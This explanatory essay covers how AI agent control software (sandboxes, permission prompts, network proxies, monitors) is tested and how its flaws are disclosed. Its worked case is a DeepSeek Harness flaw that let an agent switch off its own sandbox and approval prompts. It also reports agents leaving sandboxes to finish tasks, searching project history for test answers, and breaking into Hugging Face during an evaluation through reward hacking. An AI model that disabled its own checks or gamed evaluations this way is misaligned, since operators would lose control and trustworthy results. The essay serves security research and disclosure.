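# Testing AI Control Software for Security Flaws and Disclosing What Is Found

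## What AI control software is and how security flaws are handled

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, browsing the web or editing files. Control software is the software around an agent that limits, checks or records what it does. Some comes with the operating system, some from the company that makes the agent, and some from whoever deploys the agent. Like other software, control software contains mistakes, and a mistake can let an agent, or a person steering it, do something the operator had prohibited.

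Security researchers have spent decades learning how to find security flaws in browsers, phones and servers, and how to report them to the makers. Most of that practice carries over to control software, but the language model inside the program complicates it because the model may behave differently each time it runs.

### The path of one task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to replace an outdated library in a software project and check that everything still works. The agent has to read the repository (the folder with the project's files and their history), run commands, and download the new library from the internet.

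AI agents usually don't need permission to read. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, with a rule that allowed reads but required the user's approval for file changes, commands and network connections. Unrestricted reading carries a risk because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the text the model uses to work out its next step, so an odd instruction in a project's documentation can end up steering the agent.

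Next the agent proposes a command, and a permission system compares it with a set of rules. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026) describes how this works in Claude Code. The system checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. The "allow" rules form an allowlist of what the agent may use without asking. If an "ask" rule matches, the system shows an approval prompt and the task waits for a human.

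Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and concluded that people pay less attention to each prompt the more of them they see. Most commands that a coding agent proposes are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But it suggests that a prompt is a weak final safeguard, and vendors have added further protection in case a user approves a harmful command.

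A sandbox is an isolated environment that should keep the agent's code away from everything outside it. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read files and write inside the project folder, but have no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added it, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need approval. Sandboxes vary a lot in strength. The lightest ones, and ordinary containers, share the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the host machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that a virtual machine runs its own kernel, but is slower and more complex.

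A sandbox may also cover less than users expect. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start, while permission rules govern the agent's other tools. When Plaskett reviewed the command-line version in May 2026, the sandbox was off by default, whereas the sandbox in Cursor, a rival product, was on by default on Apple computers. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex all let users allow a particular command to run outside the sandbox.

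To get the new library from a public server, the agent sends a request through a proxy, a relay program that compares the destination with an allowlist of network addresses and refuses any that aren't on it. If the server requires a key, a careful operator keeps it in a credential store outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds it to the request on the way out, so the agent never sees the key. The allowlist permits more than it appears to. After an outside finder showed that files could leave through an approved address, Anthropic came to regard each entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

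If the agent also has to consult the library's bug tracker, it does so through the tool-connection layer, the software that links agents to outside services. Many of these links, or connectors, follow a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An operator can inspect the code of a connector that runs locally and freeze its version, but a connector on someone else's server can change after the user has approved it. Even a connector with no flaws can return text that contains malicious instructions.

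The last component is the monitor, which records or judges the agent's actions as they happen. It may be a plain log of traffic at the proxy or a classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs. Anthropic reports that the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode" catches roughly 83% of overeager actions. Isolation can interfere with monitoring. Corporate customers found that their security tools could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, so their administrators had to rely on logs exported afterwards.

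Anthropic's experience also hints at where to look for flaws. The isolation technology it took from elsewhere, which people had been attacking for years, proved dependable, but a proxy the company had written itself failed.

### Two adversaries

Control software has to withstand two kinds of opponent. One is an outsider who hijacks the agent through prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Models have become better at resisting this. On a benchmark from the testing company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts. With 100 attempts, each adapted to the results of earlier ones, the rate rose to 5 or 6%. The second rate matters more for sandbox design because planting text takes little effort, so attackers can try many times.

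The other opponent is the agent itself, with no attacker anywhere. Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox in order to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. The most serious public case is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's engineers expect this problem to change shape as models improve: a stronger model makes fewer blunders, but is better at finding a route that nobody thought to forbid. (They list a third source of harm, the user who asks for something destructive. Fixing software flaws does much less about that one.)

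The same barrier can stop both an outsider who hijacks the agent and an agent that oversteps its limits. For example, a key can't leak from the sandbox if it never enters it. But the two threats require different tests. To show that an outsider could hijack the agent, a tester has to put planted text in front of the model and see whether the model follows its instructions, perhaps over many runs. To learn what an overstepping agent could do, the tester can assume the model will attempt an action and check directly whether the software would permit it. The second kind of test is closer to ordinary security work, and its results are easier to reproduce.

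### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a weakness in software that lets someone break a security rule the software is supposed to enforce. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. The *Security Policy* of a small sandbox for coding agents on shared research computers defines a vulnerability as a flaw that lets "an agent (or attacker)" get past a protection the sandbox claims to provide. Under this definition, a flaw that allows alarming behaviour is not a vulnerability if the sandbox never claimed to prevent that behaviour.

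People who work on AI safety often need broader terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common reporting form, defines a "flaw" as any conditions that allow a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. By this definition, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice has a flaw even if all its control software works as designed. An "incident" is an event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.

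The finder of a vulnerability, who may be a person, a team or an AI system, builds a demonstration of it and then reports it to the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the software. The maintainers of RAPIDS, a family of data-science programs from the chipmaker NVIDIA, ask for a reproducible example and a statement of the impact, including the affected versions. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, ask finders to report privately rather than on the public issue list, so that attackers have less chance to use the exploit before a fix exists.

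Next, the vendor triages the problem by reproducing it, deciding whether it is a vulnerability, estimating how bad it is and working out whose code has to change. Programmers then write the fix and release it in a new version.

Around the same time, the vulnerability gets a CVE, a public identifier that lets users and their tools track it across products. The research organisation MITRE started the CVE list in 1999, and many organisations can now assign the identifiers. A public notice called an advisory follows, describing what the vulnerability allows, which versions have it and which version removes it. The advisory often includes a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a standard formula called CVSS.

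A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. The wait can be dangerous, especially with open-source software, where anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. A vendor may also release the fix well before the CVE appears, which gives users little reason to hurry.

### Ways of looking and ways of publishing

People sometimes find vulnerabilities by accident, but organisations also arrange searches for them. In a penetration test, a system's owner pays testers a fee to attack it for a set period, within agreed limits, and report the vulnerabilities they find. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities under published rules. Netscape made one of the first such offers in 1995, for its web browser. Because pay depends on results, a bounty can attract many people, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will examine a particular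 component.

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public statement of where to send reports, what testing the organisation accepts and what it will do in return, which may or may not include payment. Many policies include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and within the rules.

The finder of a vulnerability must also decide whether and how to disclose it. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, so users, attackers and the vendor can all see it at the same time. Under non-disclosure, the public hears nothing because the finder stays silent or sells the information, or because the vendor ships a silent patch, which fixes the vulnerability without revealing that it existed. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix is released or a deadline passes.

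Coordinated disclosure became the norm after a long dispute. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled thousands of machines on the early internet. The US Defense Department responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which took reports of flaws privately and passed them to vendors. Many people who found flaws came to believe that vendors ignored private reports. From 1993 they could publish full details on the Bugtraq mailing list, which embarrassed vendors into fixing flaws but also gave attackers working exploits.

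In 2000 a researcher who used the name Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a compromise under which the finder writes to the vendor first, keeps talking as long as the vendor does, and publishes if the vendor stops replying. The next year, Scott Culp of Microsoft attacked full disclosure as "information anarchy". The phrase "responsible disclosure" spread in this period and is still common. Many finders disliked it because it made anyone who published early irresponsible by definition, and in 2010 Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". An international standard for handling reports, ISO/IEC 29147, followed in 2014, and in 2020 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies. The arrangement lasted because the vendor gets time, while the finder gets credit and can still threaten to publish.

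### The DeepSeek Harness flaw

In August 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running coding agents on a developer's own computer. Within weeks, more than 215,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred it. The program ran an agent's commands in a sandbox. According to the documentation, an agent could by default write only inside its workspace and in temporary folders. *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the affected release's manual, which says that "reads and network access are not confined."

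The guarantee about writing did not hold, as Nir Zadok and Moshe Siman Tov Bustan of the security company OX Security report in *CVE-2026-82533*. The flaw was in the program's local control interface, through which the user's browser window directs the agent. The interface did not authenticate callers and trusted them based on information they supplied. Because the sandbox left networking open, the agent could also reach this interface and switch off both the sandbox and the approval prompts for its own session. If the user had made the interface reachable from other machines, a remote attacker could take over the agent and download every stored conversation.

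The failure involved several components in turn. The sandbox enforced its documented limits, but those limits still left a way to turn it off. The approval prompt never appeared because ordinary commands didn't require one. The monitor failed too, because the session log showed the change of settings as the user's own action.

To rule out the possibility that the sandbox had never worked, the researchers started two sessions with the same default settings on the same machine and gave both the same command to write outside the workspace. The sandbox blocked the command in the untouched session, but the command succeeded in the session that had lifted its own restrictions. Since the sessions differed only in that respect, this is good evidence that lifting the restrictions let the command through.

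OX Security describes the first adversary, an agent acting on text from an attacker. The flaw did not depend on the attacker, so an agent that tried the same thing on its own could also have exploited it.

Going by the dates, the disclosure looks quick and coordinated. OX Security confirmed the flaw on 24 August and reported it the same day to VulnCheck, a company with authority to assign CVEs. DeepSeek released a fixed version on 27 August, and three days later OX Security tested it and found that the flaw was gone. The CVE appeared on 8 September, and VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness &lt; 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing* lists its severity as 9.4.

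*Vulnerabilidad DeepSeek Harness* (Blanco, 2026), citing the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that users had already posted the technique in the project's public discussion pages on 13 and 14 August, two weeks before the fix. On 25 August a Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *突发！DeepSeek Harness被曝存在极危漏洞* (2026), relayed a warning from the security firm QiAnXin about installations open to the internet. The flaw it described seems to have had the same cause. QiAnXin scored it 9.8 under an older version of CVSS, and said that a working demonstration was public but that it had seen no attacks. OX Security's timeline has no entry for telling DeepSeek. The three days from report to fix are therefore weak evidence that the private report prompted the fix, and DeepSeek may have been reacting to the public posts.

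The new version fixed the root cause by no longer relying on a caller's own claim about where it is calling from. Blanco describes a one-time token that the program prints when it starts and that the caller must present. Users still had to obtain the new version. OX Security names 0.1.2-alpha.1 as the first fixed version, but according to The Hacker News, the fixed releases on npm, the public registry from which the project's instructions install the program, begin with the version after that.

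DeepSeek had given some warning. A comment in the program's code said that the check on callers "is not an auth layer", so at least one programmer knew how little it could do. A mid-August copy of DeepSeek's introductory page called the program a developer preview but warned only of incompatibility between versions. DeepSeek's security notice, the undated *Safe Use Policy*, warns that the agent may carry out commands embedded in the content it reads, even when they conflict with the task, and gives an address for reporting vulnerabilities privately. It also advises users to require human approval for any significant change and to run the program in a dedicated virtual machine or container with few privileges. Requiring approval would not have helped against this flaw, which turned off the approval prompts. A virtual machine would have kept most of the damage away from the developer's own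 files.

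## Whether breaking control software counts as safety testing

A researcher who gets an agent past its sandbox has found a software bug. Whether the researcher has also learned something about AI safety is less obvious. The argument for saying so has four steps:

1. Safety claims about AI agents rest partly on control software.
2. A flaw that nobody knows about makes such a claim false.
3. People who search as an attacker would find flaws that ordinary checks miss.
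4. Once a finder discloses a flaw, the vendor fixes it or users work around it.

If this argument is right, attacking control software exposes false safety claims and gets them corrected, which is the purpose of a safety test. But every step is open to objection, and only a narrower version of the argument is sound.

### Software flaws and the model's behaviour

A developer can argue that an agent is safe because the model won't attempt anything harmful, or because the software around the model would stop the attempt. DeepSeek relied on the software when its documentation told users that, by default, an agent could write only inside its workspace and temporary folders.

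A sceptic can reply that only arguments about the model are about AI. A bug in a proxy exists whatever model sits behind it, so finding one doesn't show what the model is disposed to do. On this view, a model is safe if it never tries to leave its sandbox and worrying if it keeps trying, whether or not the sandbox is secure.

A human tester who scripts a sandbox escape by hand provides no evidence that a model would attempt one. But developers build sandboxes because they are unsure what a model would attempt. The sandbox should hold even if they have misjudged the model, or if an outsider has hijacked it through prompt injection, in which case the model's own inclinations matter much less. The claim that a model couldn't escape even if it tried is about the software, so someone has to test the software to find out whether it is true.

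Evidence about models' dispositions also depends on control software, because developers gather much of it by watching models in sandboxes. *Why AI Agent Sandboxes Are Failing Security Tests* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face during an evaluation to reward hacking (pursuing a high score by means the developers did not intend) and to flaws in isolation. The agents needed both a tendency to cheat and a flaw to exploit. An agent that can escape its sandbox can also look for the evaluation's answers, and if it does, its score no longer measures what the evaluators wanted to know.

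Safety claims about containment depend on control software. Attacking a sandbox can't test a claim that a model will refuse to give dangerous medical advice, because that depends on the model.

### Single flaws and bug counts

Whether one unknown flaw makes a claim false depends on how the claim is worded. A single write outside the workspace refutes the claim "The agent can write only inside its workspace." But Anthropic reports an 83% catch rate for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, so a tester who gets one overeager action through has found something Anthropic had already told users to expect. To dispute the figure, the tester would need to measure a different catch rate on a representative sample of actions.

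Layers of protection also complicate the question. Firefox runs each website in its own sandboxed process. Attackers therefore try to combine a bug in the code that displays pages with a bug in the sandbox, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. A flaw in one layer removes a safety margin but may not let the attacker through. The same is true for an agent whose sandbox runs inside a virtual machine.

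Finders often publish the number of flaws they found, but this number is a poor guide to the remaining risk. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. The number rose because Mozilla had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and was finding more of the bugs that were already there. Similarly, a component may have no reported flaws because it is sound or because nobody has looked for them.

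Counting bugs also ignores how much they differ in severity and in how likely attackers are to use them. ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the Let's Encrypt certificate service, reports in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that AI-written bug reports still often get severity or exploitability wrong. Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) cites estimates from 2.6% to about 6%. That low share may not apply to AI agents, because a criminal can pick the easiest of thousands of products, while an agent determined to finish its task has only one sandbox and a strong reason to try any flaw in it.

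### What an attacker's approach adds

Developers already test their own software, so an attack is worthwhile only if it finds something those tests miss. The attack on DeepSeek Harness found that the agent could turn off its sandbox. An ordinary test that attempted a forbidden write would have missed this flaw, because the sandbox would have blocked the write.

Mozilla's security team had relied mostly on automated methods such as fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of odd input and watching for failures. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code much better than others. Elite researchers find further bugs by reasoning through the source code, but there are few of them and the work is slow. When Mozilla had AI models do this reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in one release of Firefox, and an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in another. Firefox isn't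 control software, but it has had years of expert attention, and most agent products have probably had much less.

By 2024, AI policies and company announcements routinely promised red teaming, in which people play the attacker's part. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, published that year by Michael Feffer and colleagues, surveyed company exercises and research literature and found little agreement about what the term covered. The exercises differed in what the testers examined, what resources they had and what decisions followed, and their purpose was often vague. Feffer and colleagues thought that red teaming could be valuable, but that offering it as a cure for every risk came close to security theatre, which reassures people without protecting them.

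Their criticism mainly concerned tests of models, where people may not agree on what counts as a failure. Failures are easier to identify in control software because developers often document what it should block. A vendor can still run tests for show, for instance by hiring testers to attack the strongest component and then announcing that experts have tested the product.

Since then, others have asked who does the testing and who sees the results. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that evaluators selected by a company have a conflict of interest, and that the company's terms of service deter outsiders, who fear losing their accounts. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that OpenAI doesn't disclose which reports its bounty has accepted or why, so outsiders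 can't tell whether few awards mean few flaws. According to ISRG, a good share of the AI-written vulnerability reports that open-source projects received in 2025 were worthless, but such a report received in 2026 probably contains a real bug.

Those who find flaws may also want publicity or customers. Security companies sell protection against the kinds of flaw they find, and AI companies sell the models used to find them. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether Anthropic was building hype when it restricted access to Mythos Preview. *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mozilla free use of their models, so Mozilla's enthusiasm is not quite disinterested either.

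Such motives can distort a finder's choice of target, severity rating and headline, and they probably keep many fruitless searches out of print. But they can't make an imaginary flaw reproducible on someone else's machine, so a demonstration is better evidence than the finder's description. The work Mozilla has taken on is also hard to explain as publicity. 何 reports that the Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on fixing vulnerabilities, up from about 10% a year earlier.

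### Whether fixing flaws uses them up

Disclosure does the most good if each fix leaves attackers noticeably fewer ways in. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos recall the security analyst Dan Geer's point that every fix reduces exposure if vulnerabilities are sparse, but fixing one more is "essentially irrelevant to security" if they are dense, because an attacker who loses one can use another.

In the 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Eric Rescorla reasoned that if finders are using up the supply of flaws, they should find fewer in a given release as it ages. To test this, Rescorla selected programs with at least 20 listed vulnerabilities from a US government database and dated each vulnerability by the release of the earliest affected version. This left 1,391 vulnerabilities to analyse.

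Rescorla tracked the discovery of vulnerabilities in four releases: Windows NT 4.0 (111 vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). Regressions showed no statistically significant fall in the discovery rate for any of them. Rescorla also grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all the data, which exaggerates any decline, gave vulnerabilities a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla could not rule out the possibility that the supply of vulnerabilities was not shrinking.

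This matters for disclosure because publication itself helps attackers. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the same flaw, *U* the cost of attacks after the flaw becomes public, and *R* the extra cost of attacks while only attackers know about it. Disclosing costs *U*. Keeping quiet costs *p* × (*R* + *U*) on average, so disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

*p* × (*R* + *U*) > *U*

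If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, finding and disclosing a flaw is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance that an attacker would find the same flaw, exceeds 80%. When flaws are nearly inexhaustible, that chance is close to zero. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show that finding and disclosing vulnerabilities was worth the effort.

Ozment and Schechter answered in 2006 with *Milk or Wine*, a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first. They checked old versions of the source code to find when each flaw was introduced, which is more reliable than using a database entry. Of the 140 vulnerabilities they collected from seven and a half years, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Finders reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, a statistically significant fall.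 A statistical model put the share of old flaws found at an estimated 67.6%, which implies about 129 in all and about 42 still unfound. The median old flaw survived for at least 2.6 years.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both are compatible with a slow decline in the number of remaining flaws, with half lasting two and a half years or more. Rescorla found no decline, but his samples were too small and noisy to rule one out. Ozment and Schechter detected one, but only in a single system with unusually careful developers. Neither study could measure how hard people were looking. Reports could fall because finders lost interest in old code, even if the flaws remained, and a real decline could be hidden if more people joined the search.

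*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. The density of remaining flaws fell in both programs, although newly written code was not consistently safer. But these figures count a flaw only after someone has found it, so recent releases look better than they are. One bug that Mozilla found in 2026 was 20 years old, so it had been in Firefox throughout the years that Shi and colleagues studied.

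Mozilla now expects to exhaust the supply of vulnerabilities, reasoning that "the defects are finite". Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, used the theory of computing to argue nearly the opposite, that the supply may be unlimited in practice. Spring recommended distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand a flaw. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos went further and wrote a program that endlessly produces new flawed modules each time it runs. An operator can learn little from their proof about a sandbox of fixed size. For a real product, it matters more whether finders can outpace the programmers who keep adding code. Finders have not yet exhausted the vulnerabilities in Firefox. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has found another 81, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities,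 OpenAI Says* (2026).

Testers have some chance of finding all the flaws in the part of control software that enforces a rule, because that part can be much smaller than a browser. But much of this software, like DeepSeek Harness, is new and still changing, which makes finding them all harder.

Rescorla's case is also weaker for agents than it was for the programs of 2004. It concerned routine publication of more flaws of known kinds, and Rescorla exempted research into new kinds. In a mailing-list exchange with Rescorla (2004), Ariel Waissbein said the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and solves a whole class of problems. Something like that happened when an outside report led Anthropic to reinterpret every entry on its network allowlists. In another exchange with Rescorla (2004), Birger Toedtmann objected that the cost model left out large-scale automated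 attacks. Agents are automated, so a flaw that one agent finds on its own may turn up in many sessions at once, even if no attacker has read an advisory.

Testing a sandbox is useful even if it has so many flaws that fixing one changes little, because the operator would not otherwise learn to stop relying on that sandbox alone. How much to publish is a separate question, because attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit before users update, as Lee (2026) found for Firefox in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*.

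### Estimating what remains

An operator who has fixed every flaw the testers found will still want to know how many they missed. Two independent teams of testers can estimate this by checking how many of the same flaws both teams found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

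Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws in a sandbox and the second finds 10, with 4 on both lists. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 12, or a third. If it finds a third of all flaws, then its 10 are a third of the total:

12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws, so about 12 are still unfound.

With numbers this small, the estimate is shaky. The table keeps the teams' totals at 12 and 10 and changes only the overlap.

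| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated unfound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 40 | 19 | 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 8 | 15 | 14 | 1 |

Deciding whether two reports describe the same flaw takes judgement, so one borderline match could move the answer from 12 to 7 or 21.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Rescorla assumed much the same, because different researchers would look at different parts of a program. Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) agreed that the question was open.

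Two teams that use the same AI tool are not independent. Suppose the sandbox has 30 flaws, but the tool can spot only 15 of them. One team finds 12 of those 15 and the other finds 10. The second team found two-thirds of the flaws that the tool can spot, so it probably also found about two-thirds of the first team's 12, which is 8. The formula then gives a total of 12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15 flaws, of which the teams have found 14. They would report one flaw left when there are 16. Both teams could find only the same 15 flaws, so their large overlap makes the search look more thorough than it was. An attacker with a different tool may find some of the flaws they missed.

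AI tools do show signs of such leanings. Kovacs (*Google*, 2026) reports that Google found AI-discovered vulnerabilities more likely to let an attacker run code remotely. The tools may tend to find that kind of flaw, although people may also be using them on software where it is common.

*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) gives a more direct example. The programmer who writes as pancake maintains radare2, an open-source program for analysing other software. Early in 2026, pancake fixed all the bugs that an OpenAI tool had found. That autumn, Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects produced 372 more reports. Some of the bugs may have been introduced in the meantime, but a second team using the first tool would probably have found far fewer.

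Teams can reduce this bias by using different methods. For example, one can use an AI tool while the other studies the design by hand. They should not divide the components between them, because then few flaws would be on both lists and the estimate would be too high. If both teams used the same tool, the operator should treat the estimate as a minimum.

### Four questions to ask about a finding

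Breaking control software is a safety test if it checks a particular promise and leads someone to change how far they rely on it. To judge a finding, a reader can ask:

1. Which protective claim did the finder test?
2. Can other people reproduce the result?
3. Can anyone act on it?
4. Did anyone revise the claim afterwards?

A testable claim names the product, the version, the settings and what the software should prevent. Quoting the documentation helps, because the finder and the vendor may disagree about what the vendor promised, as happened with Claude Code's sandbox.

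If reproducing a result depends on the model's choices, the finder should report how many attempts succeeded. OpenAI's safety bounty requires a finding to work at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that some flaws can do substantial damage even if they work only once. A reported success rate is more useful than a fixed threshold because readers can compare it with the number of tries an attacker would get.

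The vendor may be able to change the code, and operators may be able to change a setting, add another layer of protection or keep the agent away from valuable files. The vendor can make its claim accurate by either repairing the software or weakening the claim. The finder doesn't control whether the vendor does this, but until it does, operators who haven't heard of the finding will keep relying on a false claim.

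OX Security's work on the DeepSeek Harness flaw counts as safety testing. It tested DeepSeek's claim about where an agent could write, and others can repeat its two-session comparison on a named version. DeepSeek could change how the program recognised callers, and users could update the program or move it into a virtual machine. The claim was then withdrawn for the affected versions in the CVE record, and OX Security confirmed that the new version no longer had the flaw. OX Security presumably welcomed the attention, but its motives don't affect whether the work was safety testing.

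The 372 radare2 reports are good ordinary security work, but they don't count as safety testing. They are unusually well documented, and pancake, the maintainer, could test every one and spotted no false positives. The maintainer could also act on them, though with difficulty, because the project's policy calls for a fix within 24 hours and one person maintains it as a hobby. But radare2 isn't meant to restrain an agent, so the reports didn't test any claim about protection against agents. They would count if an operator had let an agent open untrusted files in radare2 outside its sandbox, on the assumption that opening a file is harmless, because they would then be evidence against a safety claim.

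## Getting permission to test

OX Security didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test DeepSeek Harness, because the program runs on the user's own computer. If the sandbox had been on DeepSeek's servers, the same test could have been a crime. Legality depends less on the technique than on whether someone with authority over the computer has agreed to the access.

### US hacking law

The main hacking statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. It carries criminal and civil penalties, so a company can sue a researcher even if prosecutors don't bring charges. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). The Department of Justice then brought its enforcement policy closer to that ruling, as the law firm Kaufman & Canoles describes in *Department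 of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*.

Those rules, issued in 2022, are in the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of the manual for federal prosecutors. Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department borrowed its definition from the head of the US Copyright Office. Research is in good faith if it meets three conditions:

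1. The researcher accesses the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability.
2. The researcher works in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public".
3. The researcher uses the results primarily to improve security or safety for that class of devices, machines or online services, or for their users.

Looking for flaws in order to extort the owner fails this test. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it warned that calling something research is "not a free pass" for people acting in bad faith.

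A hole in a sandbox is a security flaw, so the definition suits most testing of control software, but it fits research on model behaviour less well. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, asked the department how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Prompt injection can be a borderline case. If a model obeys planted text while all the software around it works as documented, a prosecutor might not agree that the researcher was investigating a security flaw.

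The policy also limits when prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access. Code or configuration, rather than a contract, must divide the computer into areas, and the person must knowingly enter an area that is closed to them. Breaking a website's terms of service is not enough. But a sandbox is a division made by code, so escaping from one on somebody else's server could qualify. A badly built sandbox would not be a reliable defence, because prosecutors can cite even a failed barrier as evidence that the researcher knew the area was off limits. Someone also loses authorisation once they receive and understand a clear written order to stop.

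The policy gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, and it binds only federal prosecutors, while states have their own hacking laws. It also does not affect civil claims, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes. Companies do make hacking accusations in civil cases. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking, according to Longpre and colleagues.

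The manual's text is still dated May 2022. In 2024 the department said it was exploring protection for people who disclose flaws in AI systems, but HackerOne was still waiting for guidance in January 2026.

### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress reviews exemptions to this ban every three years, and one already covers security research. In the 2024 review, AI researchers asked for another to cover tests of a model's trustworthiness, such as tests for discrimination or harmful images.

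The Librarian refused, partly because the Copyright Office concluded that several common techniques don't violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. That conclusion helps researchers, because the techniques include prompt injection, jailbreak prompts (which get a model past its built-in refusals), getting around limits on the rate of requests, and opening a new account after a ban. Breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security probably remains illegal.

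These conclusions don't apply to the CFAA. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may comply with copyright law, but a prosecutor could treat the ban notice as a written withdrawal of permission. The next copyright review is due in 2027.

### Reform in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Computer Misuse Act dates from 1990, and the security industry has campaigned for years to change it. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, as Computer Weekly reported. The government put the reform into its legislative programme in May 2026 as part of a National Security Bill. *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026) described that bill as still "forthcoming" on 3 December.

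The defence may not cover much. *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, an article in The Record, cites people briefed on the plans in May who said the defence would apply only to scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. They would also have to be British nationals with a particular accreditation, which about 300 people hold, or 0.4% of the profession. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

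On those terms, a researcher who tried to get out of a hosted agent's sandbox would have no defence, because that isn't scanning. Accredited people would also have to do the tests personally, and the government had not said whether a test run by an AI agent would count. For now, researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. A senior police officer told one researcher, who had entered a criminal's network during an investigation, that prosecutors would take the public interest into account.

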